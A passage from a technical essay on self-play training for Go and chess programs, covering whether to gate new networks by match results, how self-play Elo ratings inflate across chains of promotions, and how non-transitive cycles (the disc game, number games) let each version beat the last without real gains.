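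Michel van den Bergh, who had warned in the same thread against reading progress into selected matches, took a middle position. He argued that the best threshold depends on how often training produces improvements and how often it produces regressions, but nobody knew those proportions, and they were likely to change quickly. Developers of conventional chess programs use a very strict threshold when they don't know the proportions, and it works well for them. But a regression in a network may turn into an improvement after more training, so accepting one might do little harm and could even help.

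A week later, Lyudmil Antonov argued that the rule had slowed the project down. He pointed to three long dips in the rating graph and said it had taken about 30 networks in total to get back to the same level. He conceded that the slowdown had begun before the rule changed. Dorus Peelen replied that the graph was misleading, because it put network 92 at 130 points below network 83, although 92 had finished 20 points ahead when they played each other. Meanwhile, kostuek was playing the same network 83 against network 94 from a set of prepared openings, and after 64 games 94 was about 40 points behind. The standard error after 64 games is over 40 points if there are no draws, so this result does not contradict Peelen's.

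None of this could settle the question, because LCZero had no second run with the old gate for comparison. On 7 April, a user asked why network 102 was in use when it had measured more than 100 points weaker than network 101. Linscott answered that he had moved the limit to −150 points, a score of about 30 percent, because the openings in the matches still varied too little. At that level, the gate could catch only a serious failure.

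### Why training survives weak checkpoints

Antonov also compared the rule to natural selection. He argued that harmful mutations are far more common than useful ones, so a population in which every mutant breeds will decline. Peelen answered that the optimiser trains these networks rather than breeding them, and that each training step pulls the network towards the results of a search.

Pollack and Blair's learner needed the gate because its changes were random, and without the gate to give them a direction, the weights would have drifted. In AlphaZero, the search provides the direction. It adds so much strength to the raw network that even a checkpoint that has lost 50 points chooses far better moves with search than without it, so training on the search results still improves it. Tian makes the same point in his slides, where he describes look-ahead as the way new knowledge arises and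 lists "No evaluation needed" among AlphaZero's features.

Search also gives a way to estimate how much data quality a gate protects. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations per move made their final network about 200 points stronger. At that rate, a generator that is 50 points weaker plays about as well as the old one would with 16 percent fewer simulations. AlphaZero's designers made a far larger cut, halving the simulations per move in self-play from 1,600 to 800. By this estimate, the change weakened play in the training games by about 200 points and halved the search each game needed.

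Wu ran a controlled test of accepting weaker games in KataGo's training in order to play more of them. Each game gives the network a search result to learn from at every move but only one final result, so it has much less data for learning to predict the winner than for learning move probabilities. Wu therefore had KataGo search thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 positions in the search tree at first, and quickly on the rest, with 100. The program recorded training examples only from the thorough searches. Without this technique, training took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength.

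This qualifies AlphaGo Zero's reason for having a gate, which was to generate the best possible data. Weaker play can be worth accepting if it brings enough extra games. Quality still mattered in Wu's method, which kept the thorough searches for the examples that teach the network which moves to choose.

The replay buffer limits the damage further. ELF OpenGo's buffer held 500,000 games, and about 13,000 new ones (13 per training step) arrived before the next network was ready. A bad network could therefore supply less than 3 percent of the buffer before it was replaced. Tian and colleagues report that the buffer typically held games from more than 25 networks. They expected switching networks mid-game to do little additional harm, and in tests the effect was mild.

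A poor network's games can even help to repair it. If it overrates a certain attack, its search will steer towards positions where the attack is possible. It will lose many of those games, and training on the results will lower its estimate. If a gate rejects the network, those games are never played, and the mistake has to be corrected using games from the current best network, which may not have the same flaw. Jkiliani expected a similar effect from LCZero's network 59, which seemed to overfit a little. He thought its data would help prevent overfitting for a while.

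These safeguards have limits. When Tian and colleagues continued their main run with a very low learning rate, training became unstable. They suspected that the new networks were nearly identical, so a buffer with games from many of them no longer had any variety. A strict gate would not have helped, because even fewer networks would have contributed games.

Another fault appeared near the start of that run. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early, and the buffer filled with short games that White had won. Training on those games could have reinforced the overestimate and led to more early resignations. ELF OpenGo avoided this by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins from the buffer. A match between two successive networks might easily have missed the fault, because both could have had the same bias.

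A gate is most useful for catching problems that are new in a checkpoint, such as a damaged file, a bug in a new version of the training code or a badly chosen learning rate. One participant in Linscott's thread preferred a gate for this reason and gave the example of a 300-point loss, which even a very loose threshold would detect.

### From strict gates to none

Several other projects chose rules between AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's, or copied one of the two. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, adapted Leela Zero's code to play on a 9×9 board and to aim for large winning margins. *Minigo* describes a reproduction of AlphaZero on Google's cloud computers. With these two included, the rules range from strict to absent:

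| Project | What a new network needs before it generates games |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | a win rate above 55 percent over 400 games |
| Leela Zero | evidence of a 55 percent win rate in a sequential test |
| KataGo, 2019 run | at least 100 wins in 200 games |
| LCZero, from 29 March 2018 | a loss of no more than 50 Elo points (150 from 7 April) |
| SAI, second run | the best result among ten candidates |
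| SAI, first run | nothing |
| AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo main run, Minigo | nothing |

Leela Zero began in October 2017, before the AlphaZero preprint, and Peelen remarked in April 2018 that it had never switched to AlphaZero's method. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin et al., 2022) still describes gating as part of its training, which ended on 15 February 2021. But the gate did not control all of its training data. Wu notes that Leela Zero at times also trained on games by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably made it learn faster than it would have alone.

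Leela Zero kept the gate and became superhuman. Minigo promoted every network, according to a participant in Linscott's thread, and after ten days on 800 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, it played evenly with Leela Zero. The tie is not evidence for either rule because the two projects had such different resources.

KataGo, which kept a gate, is the best evidence that a gate need not make training inefficient. Wu estimated that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, which had no gate, with about one fiftieth of the computation. Most of that gain came from other improvements, and the gate's own contribution is unknown because none of Wu's comparison runs removed it. KataGo also makes each candidate a weighted average of several recent snapshots of the network, which partly serves the same purpose as the gate by smoothing out fluctuations before the match begins. KataGo's training guide describes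 the gatekeeper, the program that runs the matches, as optional and says users can accept every new network instead.

Morandin and colleagues tried both approaches in SAI. In the first of two training runs, they replaced the network after every 2,000 or so self-play games without testing the new one. In the second, they saved ten networks at regular intervals during each round of training, played all ten against the previous network and promoted the one with the best result. They called this weak gating. It avoids the worst of the new networks but never keeps the old one, because the best of the ten takes over even if it scores below 50 percent.

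Morandin and colleagues could not tell whether this improved learning, but it seemed to reduce swings in strength. The reason may be that their buffer held games from only 4 to 20 networks, so one bad network could supply 5 to 25 percent of the training data, far more than in ELF OpenGo. A small project whose buffer covers few networks therefore has more to gain from a filter than a large project does. The two runs do not prove this, since Morandin and colleagues changed the training settings several times and altered part of the network between runs.

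In a later project, some of the same researchers went back to the strict rule. Pasqualini and colleagues trained a 9×9 program to predict the margin of victory instead of the winner, and promoted a network only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games against the current best. They tested a candidate after every 2,000 self-play games. Over 1.4 million games, fewer than 60 of about 700 candidates passed.

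When candidates kept failing the gate, Pasqualini and colleagues enlarged the network or lowered the learning rate, and they stopped training after 40 rounds without a promotion. The finished program was much weaker than SAI. The unusual training target could explain the early stop, so this result does not count against the gate. The network also learned to win by large margins, while the gate counted only wins. The program often tried to increase its lead in balanced positions when a narrow win would have been enough, and lost as a result.

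The study that comes closest to testing the gate alone is *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019), in which Liu, Zhou and colleagues built a program for a two-player version of Chinese Checkers with six pieces a side. To pass their gate, a new network had to score more than 55 percent against the best earlier one. It also played a human, whose varied play was meant to reveal whether it had overfitted to one style. The team then tried other thresholds, other opponents and a version that stored no best network and continued training with the latest one.

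These variations made little difference to how often the trained program beat human players. Liu and colleagues call the experiments initial, give no figures for them and leave the question open. A gate that sped up or slowed learning by a few percent would also have been hard to notice in their set-up. Before self-play began, the network had already learned from games played by a simple rule that always prefers the longest forward move, and self-play then produced only about 180 games every two hours.

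Projects without a gate still need matches to decide which network to release. In ELF OpenGo's main run, strength varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, even when Tian and colleagues measured it against much weaker opponents. After 1.5 million training steps, they therefore compared checkpoints in pairs and chose the one from step 1.29 million instead of the last one. Peelen had recommended the same approach to LCZero, with strict tests for choosing the strongest network and almost none for deciding which network generates the games.

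## Do wins over successive versions add up to a true gain in strength?

To say that one version is stronger than another, one has to say against which opponents. Researchers in coevolution, the field in which players improve by competing with one another (Pollack and Blair's backgammon networks are an example), often left this open when they wrote of progress. Thomas Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, separated three meanings of the word. In all of them a new player does better than an older one, and only the opponents differ:

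- local progress means doing better against the current opponents;
- historical progress means doing better against all the opponents that have appeared in the run so far;
- global progress means doing better against every possible opponent.

When people say that a Go program has become stronger, they usually mean something close to global progress. Nobody can measure that directly, because there are far too many possible opponents to play.

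A gate measures the narrowest form of local progress, which is progress against a single opponent. The current best would score 50 percent on average against a copy of itself, so a candidate that scores 55 percent does better against that one player than the current best does. The match does not measure how either would do against other players. Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), gives an extreme example in which player A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats nobody except A. If A were the current best, Z would pass the gate with a perfect score.

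Such an extreme case is unlikely in AlphaGo Zero, where each candidate is the previous one with 1,000 more steps of training. A milder version is plausible, in which each candidate wins partly by exploiting weaknesses specific to that opponent. Over many promotions, these wins would raise the measured ratings by more than the true gain in strength. One can check for this effect by playing the last network in a chain against the first.

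### Eleven promotions in Leela Zero

Between 22 April and 14 May 2018, Leela Zero promoted eleven networks in a row. In the forum discussion with ez4u, Vargo worked out what the eleven matches implied for a game between the newest network and the one that started the chain. Vargo multiplied the odds (wins divided by losses) from each match. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C with the same odds, then A should beat C with odds of 9 to 4, or 69 percent of the time. This is the same as adding Elo differences, which are logarithms of the odds.

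| Promotion | Games won | Score | Implied win rate over the starting network | Implied lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | 243 of 437 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 39 |
| 25 April | 235 of 433 | 54.3% | 59.8% | 69 |
| 29 April | 254 of 443 | 57.3% | 66.6% | 120 |
| 2 May | 239 of 413 | 57.9% | 73.3% | 175 |
| 4 May | 226 of 412 | 54.9% | 76.9% | 209 |
| 6 May | 253 of 429 | 59.0% | 82.7% | 272 |
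| 7 May | 239 of 433 | 55.2% | 85.5% | 308 |
| 8 May | 235 of 426 | 55.2% | 87.9% | 344 |
| 8 May | 240 of 426 | 56.3% | 90.4% | 389 |
| 9 May | 235 of 428 | 54.9% | 91.9% | 423 |
| 14 May | 232 of 424 | 54.7% | 93.2% | 456 |

(Vargo's list has 433 games for the third match, but the running totals only work with 443, so the smaller number is probably a typing error.)

Vargo then played the oldest and newest networks in the chain against each other for 100 games, with 3,201 search visits per move. The newest network won 78 to 22, a lead of 220 Elo points, which is less than half the predicted 456.

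Vargo at first suspected that the shortfall came from the small sample, since the direct match had only 100 games. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 69 to 85 percent, or from 138 to 301 points, and the prediction lies far outside it. The prediction also has sampling error. Each of the eleven matches behind it measures a difference with a standard error of about 17 points, so the sum of eleven independent matches has a standard error of 56. The direct match has a standard error of 42. The shortfall of 236 points is more than three times the combined standard error, which is too large to attribute to random error that was equally likely to raise or lower the results.

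The eleven matches include only those that ended in a promotion, so luck in them tended to favor the candidate. The direct match implies an average gain of 20 points per promotion, or a true win rate of 52.9 percent. Moha had guessed that most promoted networks had true win rates of about 52 percent, which would put the whole chain at 153 points. At 53 percent, it would be 230. Selection bias could therefore explain the entire shortfall if the candidates were as close in strength to their predecessors as moha thought.

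The formula might also be wrong, because odds don't always multiply. Another user, dfan, showed this with a game in which each player picks a random number and the higher number wins. Alice picks from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice about 87 percent of the time, and Carol beats Bob equally often. Multiplying the odds gives Carol about a 98 percent chance against Alice, but she wins every game. The formula's prediction is too low here, though it was too high for Leela Zero's chain.

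Moha suggested a different model for Go, in which each player's errors over a game add up to a total that follows a normal curve, and the player with the smaller total wins. Applying a normal curve instead of the Elo formula to the eleven results raises the predicted win rate to 95 percent, which makes the discrepancy larger. A curve that levels off sooner than Elo's would reduce it, but nobody in the discussion gave a reason to expect one.

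Bill Spight, another participant, thought the main cause was that Go involves many skills. A network can beat its predecessor by improving in some skills while getting worse in others, and the win rate combines these changes into one number. Spight compared the effect to regression to the mean. Very tall fathers have tall sons, but on average the sons are not quite as tall as their fathers. Similarly, a network that does well against its predecessor should also do well against older networks, but by less than the multiplied odds suggest. The extreme case is a circle, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A.

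Another comparison from the same weeks also suggests inflation. ELF OpenGo's much stronger network beat Leela Zero's 132nd network in 93 percent of games. Four promotions later, when the self-play graph had risen by about 150 points, ELF beat the 136th network in 94 percent. A true gain of 150 points should have lowered ELF's win rate from 93 to about 85 percent. Each match had 400 games, so noise is unlikely to explain why it didn't fall. Lucky promotions could explain it, as could skills that work mainly against closely related networks. The user who noticed this, jokkebk, suggested a third possibility, that Leela Zero's style had moved closer to ELF's, which would leave the weaker side fewer chances.

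Replaying the eleven matches would help separate these causes. If the new scores added up to about 220 points, luck had inflated the old ones. If they still added up to about 456, the gains would be real against each predecessor but would not carry over in full to older networks.

### Chess ratings above 11,000

The longer the chain of successive versions, the further the self-play rating can drift from real strength. In early 2019, the Leela Chess Zero blog reported that the self-play rating of its T30 training run had climbed above 11,000. Newcomers often took this for a real rating, when 3,400 to 3,500 was more realistic. The two scales may have different zero points, but a lead of 11,000 points would still mean that the weaker player wins one game in 10²⁷, which is not meaningful in chess. Leela Zero's graph had the same problem. In 2018, dfan remarked that the program had not really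 gained the 11,000 points shown on it.

In chess, the opening moves probably made the inflation worse. Adding up match results makes sense only if A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. LCZero's early matches covered only a few openings, and van den Bergh pointed out in Linscott's thread that the networks' preferred openings changed over time. One match might therefore measure a gain in one opening and the next a gain in another, so their sum would not measure the gain in any single opening. Van den Bergh thought this was a more serious problem than the bias from using the same matches for gating and for measuring progress.

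The project addressed this with Ordo, a program that computes all players' ratings from all results at once instead of adding each new difference to the last total. Suppose B beats A, C beats B and C beats A, with the winner scoring 60 percent in each match and all matches having the same number of games. Adding the first two results puts C 141 points above A, while the direct match puts C 70 points above A. An Elo formula fitted to all three results gives 94 points. The fit cannot reproduce every result, so it distributes the discrepancy across all three.

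A joint fit only helps if the data include games between versions that are far apart. When every network has played only its neighbours, the fit returns the same differences as the separate matches, so Leela Zero's eleven matches would still give 456 points. Adding Vargo's match between the first and last versions would lower the figure to a little over 300. This is nearer to the direct match's 220 than to 456 because the direct match measures the whole gap more precisely than the sum of the eleven matches does. Elo also gives each player only one number. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that such ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero.

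### ELF OpenGo's three rating curves

ELF OpenGo is a cleaner case than Leela Zero because its main run had no gate. Tian and colleagues compared checkpoints at fixed intervals, whatever their strength, so selection for lucky winners cannot have raised the ratings. They computed self-play Elo from consecutive pairs of checkpoints, once with checkpoints 25,000 minibatches (training steps) apart and once with them 50,000 apart. Both curves rose fairly steadily, but the one with 25,000-minibatch spacing rose higher.

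They give two reasons for the inflation. A checkpoint's rating goes up whenever it beats the one just before it, even if it would do badly against earlier ones. Comparing more pairs also tends to raise the ratings, which they attribute to the Elo calculation being nonlinear.

The second reason needs a qualification, because the number of pairs would not matter if win rates followed the Elo formula exactly. Two steps of 55 percent add up to about 70 points, the same as one step of 60 percent. A persistent gap between the curves therefore means the formula does not fit. Perhaps win rates level off faster than it assumes, or a checkpoint's advantage over its immediate predecessor partly disappears against older ones, as Spight expected. Either way, self-play ratings can rise too fast without any lucky promotions, so selection bias may not fully explain Leela Zero's chain.

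Tian and colleagues also computed a third curve, from a tournament in which all the checkpoints at intervals of 50,000 minibatches played one another. It showed the program getting weaker in places, most clearly between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches. Self-play Elo missed this decline. The third curve used Nash averaging, a method that Balduzzi and colleagues had introduced the year before. It works as follows:

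1. Every version plays every other, which gives a table of win rates p_ij, the share of games that version i wins against version j.
2. Each win rate becomes a log-odds value, A_ij = ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)). An even match gives 0, a win rate of 55 percent gives 0.2 and one of 99 percent gives 4.6.
3. The table then serves as the payoffs of a game between two imaginary managers. Each picks a version, or a mixture of versions with chosen probabilities, and receives the expected log-odds of the pick against the other manager's pick.
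4. One looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game, a mixture that no version beats on average. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly (the one with maximum entropy). Balduzzi and colleagues proved that there is exactly one of these.
5. A version's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. With p\* for the mixture, the ratings are A · p\*.

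No version can rate above zero, and every version in the mixture rates exactly zero.

If one version beats all the others, the mixture consists of that version alone, and every other version's rating is its log-odds against that version. Nash averaging can therefore reveal a decline that matches between consecutive versions miss. Suppose a late checkpoint beats every other. The step-300,000 checkpoint wins 10 percent of its games against it, and the step-400,000 checkpoint wins only 7 percent. The step-400,000 checkpoint may still win 55 percent of its games against the step-300,000 one. Self-play Elo would then rise by 35 points, while the Nash averaging rating would fall by the equivalent of 68.

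The method also handles near-copies, which are common in self-play because neighbouring checkpoints often play alike. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of three players that beat one another in a circle, each winning 99 percent of its games against the next. A plain average of log-odds correctly rates all three at zero. But if a copy of one player is added, the plain average rates the player that beats it about 200 Elo points above zero and the player that loses to it about 200 below. Nash averaging splits the copied player's share of the mixture between the two copies and leaves every rating at zero.

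Ranking players by their average score has another weakness, which the coevolution researcher Ficici proved and Miconi describes in his thesis. A new opponent can put a champion back on top after others have replaced it. This never has to happen if the project uses Nash equilibria as the standard instead and never discards an opponent.

Nash averaging requires far more games than a chain of matches between consecutive checkpoints. ELF OpenGo's tournament of about 30 checkpoints had 435 pairings, while a chain would have needed 29. The Nash equilibrium can also be unstable. In one example by Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results shifts the equilibrium mixture from an even split between two players to a single player, and a third player's rating drops by about 260 Elo points.

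*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging offers no way to give important tasks more weight, and that it may judge players on only a few tasks even when plenty of data exist. In a tournament between checkpoints, a few strong versions can therefore determine every rating. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory, extended to other payoffs. It still treats Nash averaging's resistance to copies as a key strength. Payoff ratings, which extend the method to games with more than two players, do not guarantee that resistance.

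The more basic limit is that the ratings depend on which checkpoints are compared. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn of "garbage in, garbage out". If every checkpoint has the same blind spot, no match between them will expose it, however the results are averaged.

### Tables and pools of past versions

A full table of results is informative even without a rating formula. Coevolution researchers call such tables master tournaments. Miconi and Channon used them in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* for two populations of simulated creatures that competed for control of a cube over 500 generations. A complete table would have needed 250,000 pairings, so they played 2,500, using roughly every tenth champion from each population.

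They coloured each cell by the winner, which revealed two patterns that a single rising curve would have hidden. In an ideal run, every champion beats all earlier opponents, so the colours divide along the table's diagonal. In practice, a champion often loses to an opponent that its own ancestor could beat. This shows up as an isolated cell of the wrong colour, or as a stripe if the loss lasts. The second pattern is a run of similar neighbouring columns, which suggests that evolution has settled on one type of creature. In one run this happened early, and the later champions of that population were mostly variations on the same design.

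The table can also provide a partial test of global progress by comparing how two versions from different points in a run perform against opponents from later in the run, which neither faced in training. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* used this idea in a study of simulated predator and prey robots.

The study, published in 2025, compared four training methods, with ten runs of each. With all four, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from still later in training, but only one method improved without setbacks. The test is still limited because those opponents descend from the same run and have adapted to the same rivals.

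Good results against past versions are even weaker evidence of a true gain in strength. Miconi says that treating them as proof of global progress is like testing a program on its own training data. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano in which some robots evolved against all earlier champions and others only against recent ones. The first group became more reliable at beating its own ancestors, but in some conditions it lost to the second group.

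Tables also become less informative as the versions in them grow further apart. Once a network wins every game against an old version, its score against that version cannot rise any further, even if the network improves. Spight suggested handicaps for this reason. A Go network would have to beat its predecessor on even terms, an older version after giving it a small advantage, and a still older one after giving it two stones. If it failed any of these tests, it had probably lost a skill that the older version had. Later in the discussion with ez4u, Moha replied that each candidate should be slightly stronger anyway, because it is the last network with a little more training.

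Playing only the latest version against a pool of past ones takes less compute than filling in a table. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, did this for QZero, a Go program that trained for five months on seven GPUs without tree search. QZero has no gate, and its self-play always uses recent parameters. Separate evaluators draw a past network at random, play the latest one against it and record a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss. They keep the last ten results for each past network, and the average of these is that network's history score. The sum of the scores over the pool gives a curve that Liu and Wang call the history score gain.

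Ten games give only a rough estimate of the win rate against a single opponent, since the standard error in an even match is 16 percentage points. For the average over a pool of 100 networks, it falls to 1.6 points. The ten results may also come from different versions of the "latest" network, because QZero's learner produces new parameters every 15 seconds. But a program that had begun to cycle through strategies, or had forgotten how to beat its older versions, would score lower against the pool, and a gate against the current best would not detect that decline.

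QZero's curve was almost a straight line, which Liu and Wang read as steady improvement with no sign of levelling off. As they describe the calculation, however, the sum grows with the pool of past networks. Even if the latest network scored only 50 percent against every past version, each network added to the pool would contribute half a point, so a pool growing at a constant rate would produce a straight line without any progress. Either the slope or the average score per past network would distinguish steady improvement from no progress.

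Even a high average would only show progress over earlier versions. For an outside check, Liu and Wang entered QZero on an online Go platform, where it settled at 5 dan against human players, with an estimated Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100.

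## How can every version beat the last while none gets stronger?

A program can beat its previous version again and again without getting stronger if its versions beat one another in a circle. In the 2018 discussion with ez4u, a Go player posting as Uberdude described how this could happen to Leela Zero, using three hypothetical versions. A has the best positional judgement, B is good at capturing races, and C is good at ladders, which are long forced chases across the board. B beats A by winning the capturing races, C beats B because B misreads ladders, and A's judgement is enough to beat C.

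Suppose the stronger side in each pairing wins 60 percent of the games. A payoff matrix lists the results, with each row giving one player's win rate against the player at the head of each column:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A game is transitive for a group of players if, whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z, X also beats Z. The results in this table are non-transitive because C beats B and B beats A, but A beats C.

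Suppose A is the current best and new candidates must pass AlphaGo Zero's gate, a 55 percent win rate over 400 games. B's true win rate against A is 60 percent, so it passes about 98 percent of the time. C then passes just as easily against B, and so does a later candidate that plays like A against C. Each promotion adds about 70 points to a rating that sums match results. The rating has risen 211 points after three promotions and more than 2,100 after 30, but at both points the program plays as it did at the start.

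These promotions don't depend on luck, so a rematch would again end near 60 percent, and longer matches would only make the gate promote these players more reliably.

A match against all three players exposes the circle. Each player averages 50 percent against the three, so a candidate that needed 55 percent over 400 games, split evenly among A, B and C, would pass only about 2 percent of the time. In a real run, the pool of opponents would contain only the versions promoted so far, so B would still pass, because A would be its only opponent. C would then score 60 percent against B and 40 percent against A, and fail.

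Near-copies in the pool can distort this average. For example, a candidate that plays like B would score 57 percent against eight near-copies of A and one each of B and C, and would pass. Nash averaging avoids this problem.

### Splitting the results into ratings and a circle

Most groups of players combine some ranking with some cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that any two-player zero-sum game with equal roles is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They use "transitive" in a stricter sense than the one above, meaning that each player v has a rating f(v) and its result against w is exactly f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, each player's results average zero over all opponents, so a player that beats one opponent must lose to another.

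For a table of win rates, the split takes four steps:

1. Turn each win rate into log-odds, as in Nash averaging.
2. Average each player's row, including the zero for playing itself. This average is the player's rating.
3. Subtract one rating from the other to get the transitive part of each pairing.
4. Subtract that from the measured log-odds. What remains is the cyclic part.

For the circle of A, B and C, every row averages zero. All three ratings are equal, and the whole table is cyclic. Now suppose instead that B beats A 70 percent of the time, C beats B 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. The ratings come out at −0.42 for A, 0 for B and 0.42 for C:

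| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C against B | 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C against A | 60% | 0.41 | 0.84 | −0.43 |

One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points. A gate would measure a gain of 147 points at each promotion, but the ratings rise by only 73. The other half of the measured gain comes from the circle, and the program loses it when C plays A.

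These ratings hold only for this group of players. If we add a copy of A to the table, the gain from B to C falls from 73 points to 35, although no result has changed. So the split measures how much of a set of results a single ranking can explain, not how strong a player is in general.

The players in the second example have a clear order, since C beats both others and B beats A, yet half of each promotion's measured gain is cyclic. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can get the order wrong in this kind of game, where the order is consistent but the log-odds do not add up. Suppose player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55 percent of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95 percent. Elo rates player 2 above player 1 because player 2 wins more games in total. A gate would instead replace player 2 with player 1. Which of them is stronger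 depends on how often one expects to meet player 3.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as a loop in which a learning algorithm looks for a new player that does better against the current one. This works in a transitive game because the opponent's rating is only a constant in the result, so any change that raises the score against one opponent raises it against all of them.

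Pollack and Blair's networks learned best against the current champion, not a fixed opponent. This may be because, under the Elo formula, a small improvement raises a player's win rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). For a player that already wins 99 percent of its games, that effect is 4 percent of what it would be in an even match, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Self-play always provides an even match, but it relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones.

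To show how that assumption can fail, Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game. A player is a point inside a circle, given by two coordinates, and the result of v against w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If the players are arranged around a clock face, each one beats every player less than half a turn behind it and loses to every player less than half a turn ahead. The player at one o'clock beats the player at twelve, two beats one, and so on around to twelve, which beats eleven. Four also beats twelve, eight beats four, and twelve beats eight, so the disc contains a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

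Suppose the clock has a radius of 1, φ is the log-odds of winning, and each round of training moves the player forward by one hour. Each new version then wins 62 percent of its games against the last, which would nearly always be enough to pass AlphaGo Zero's gate. The chained rating rises by 87 points per promotion, so after twelve promotions it is more than 1,000 points higher, even though the player is back where it started.

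The newest version also beats more than just its predecessor:

| Opponent | Newest version's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 version back | 62% |
| 3 versions back | 73% |
| 5 versions back | 62% |
| 6 versions back | 50% |
| 9 versions back | 27% |
| 12 versions back | 50% |

A test against the last five versions would therefore give an average of 68 percent, and nobody would suspect a problem. In the Leela Zero discussion, Bill Spight thought that playing the previous three or four winners would probably be enough to check for progress. That works for a circle of three players, but not for one of twelve. The pool of opponents has to reach back more than halfway around the circle, and nobody knows in advance how many players the circle has.

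The safest player in the disc game sits at the exact centre and breaks even against everyone, but self-play does not find it. The direction that most improves a player's result against a copy of itself is always at a right angle to the line from the centre to the player, so a straight step in that direction ends slightly further out. A player at the rim loses 73 percent of its games against the opponent best suited to beat it. Self-play that starts near the centre therefore makes the player more exploitable, even though each new version beats the last.

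Balduzzi and colleagues also compared self-play with methods that train against a population of earlier players (policy-space response oracles). They used two games with strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each side secretly divides ten coins among three areas and the side with more coins in an area wins it. The other was a smooth game about placing servers near customers. For the same amount of training, self-play did worst in both.

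That comparison was between self-play's final player and entire populations. Keeping every player that self-play had produced narrowed its deficit in the server game, but it still did worst. In Blotto, it then slightly outperformed two of the three population methods. Self-play had found useful Blotto players along the way, and much of its poor result came from keeping only the last one, as a gate does.

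### Number games

Watson and Pollack studied this problem in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). They wanted a setting simple enough to show whether populations stopped improving because of circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They devised three "number games" in which a player is just a few numbers, so anyone can compare its true quality with how well it seems to do against its rivals. In such games, a population can pass through the same strategies more than once although each step looks like an improvement. They also found that a population can swing back and forth without circles, simply because a player's quality has several dimensions.

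In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals give the rule of the intransitive numbers game. Each player is a pair (x, y). Two players compare only the number on which they are closer, and the higher one wins. So (0, 0) beats (−1, 2), because their x values are closer than their y values and 0 is more than −1. Similarly, (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) on y, and (2, 1) beats (0, 0) on y.

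They then studied a learner that makes a small random change to its numbers and keeps the result if it beats the current version. This is a gate with no other form of learning, much like Pollack and Blair's first backgammon learner. They considered games in which the winner depends only on the difference between the two players, which means that the same set of steps wins wherever the learner stands. After n accepted steps, its expected position is n times the average winning step, while its random scatter grows only with √n. The average winning step therefore decides what happens in the long run:

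| Average winning step | What happens over many promotions |
|---|---|
| would itself win | steady progress, and later versions almost always beat early ones |
| is zero | aimless wandering, and an early version keeps beating some later ones |
| would itself lose | steady movement in the wrong direction, and later versions almost always lose to early ones |

The intransitive numbers game contains circles, but they don't trap the learner, so it belongs in the top row. Half of the winning steps raise both numbers. The other half raise one number and lower the other by more, but these steps partly cancel each other out, and on average across all winning steps both numbers go up.

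The bottom row shows the worst outcome for a gate. Each promoted version really does beat the one before it, yet the first version would beat nearly all of its successors.

Funes and Pujals also tried generating several changed versions at once and keeping the winner of a tournament among them, which prevents movement in the wrong direction but not aimless wandering. Their second remedy was to require a new version to beat the last N versions. If the game is perfectly balanced, so that the average winning step is zero, this doesn't help either, however large N is. They consider such balance vanishingly rare among all possible games. Their proofs for the two remedies cover only symmetric games with three winning and three losing directions, and in all their games the better player wins every time.

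Progress also gets harder near the top. If the numbers have an upper limit, a best player can exist, but the learner never settles on it, because fewer of the winning steps lead upwards as it gets closer. Spight suspected that something similar happens in Go, with aimless drift near the "hilltop" once little real improvement is left to find.

Circling is also easy to miss when researchers keep only the best player of each generation, as is usual in coevolution. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that such records cannot reveal the common ways coevolution fails. They stored whole populations and compared how the newest and oldest populations did against all stored opponents. In number games and rock-paper-scissors, this let them tell circling from steady progress. The result can change drastically with how many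 generations are stored, just as a check in the disc game depends on how far back it goes.

### Do real games have circles?

The disc and number games are artificial, chosen to make cycles easy to study. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that the games people actually play are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among players of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest among middling players, and narrow again near perfect play.

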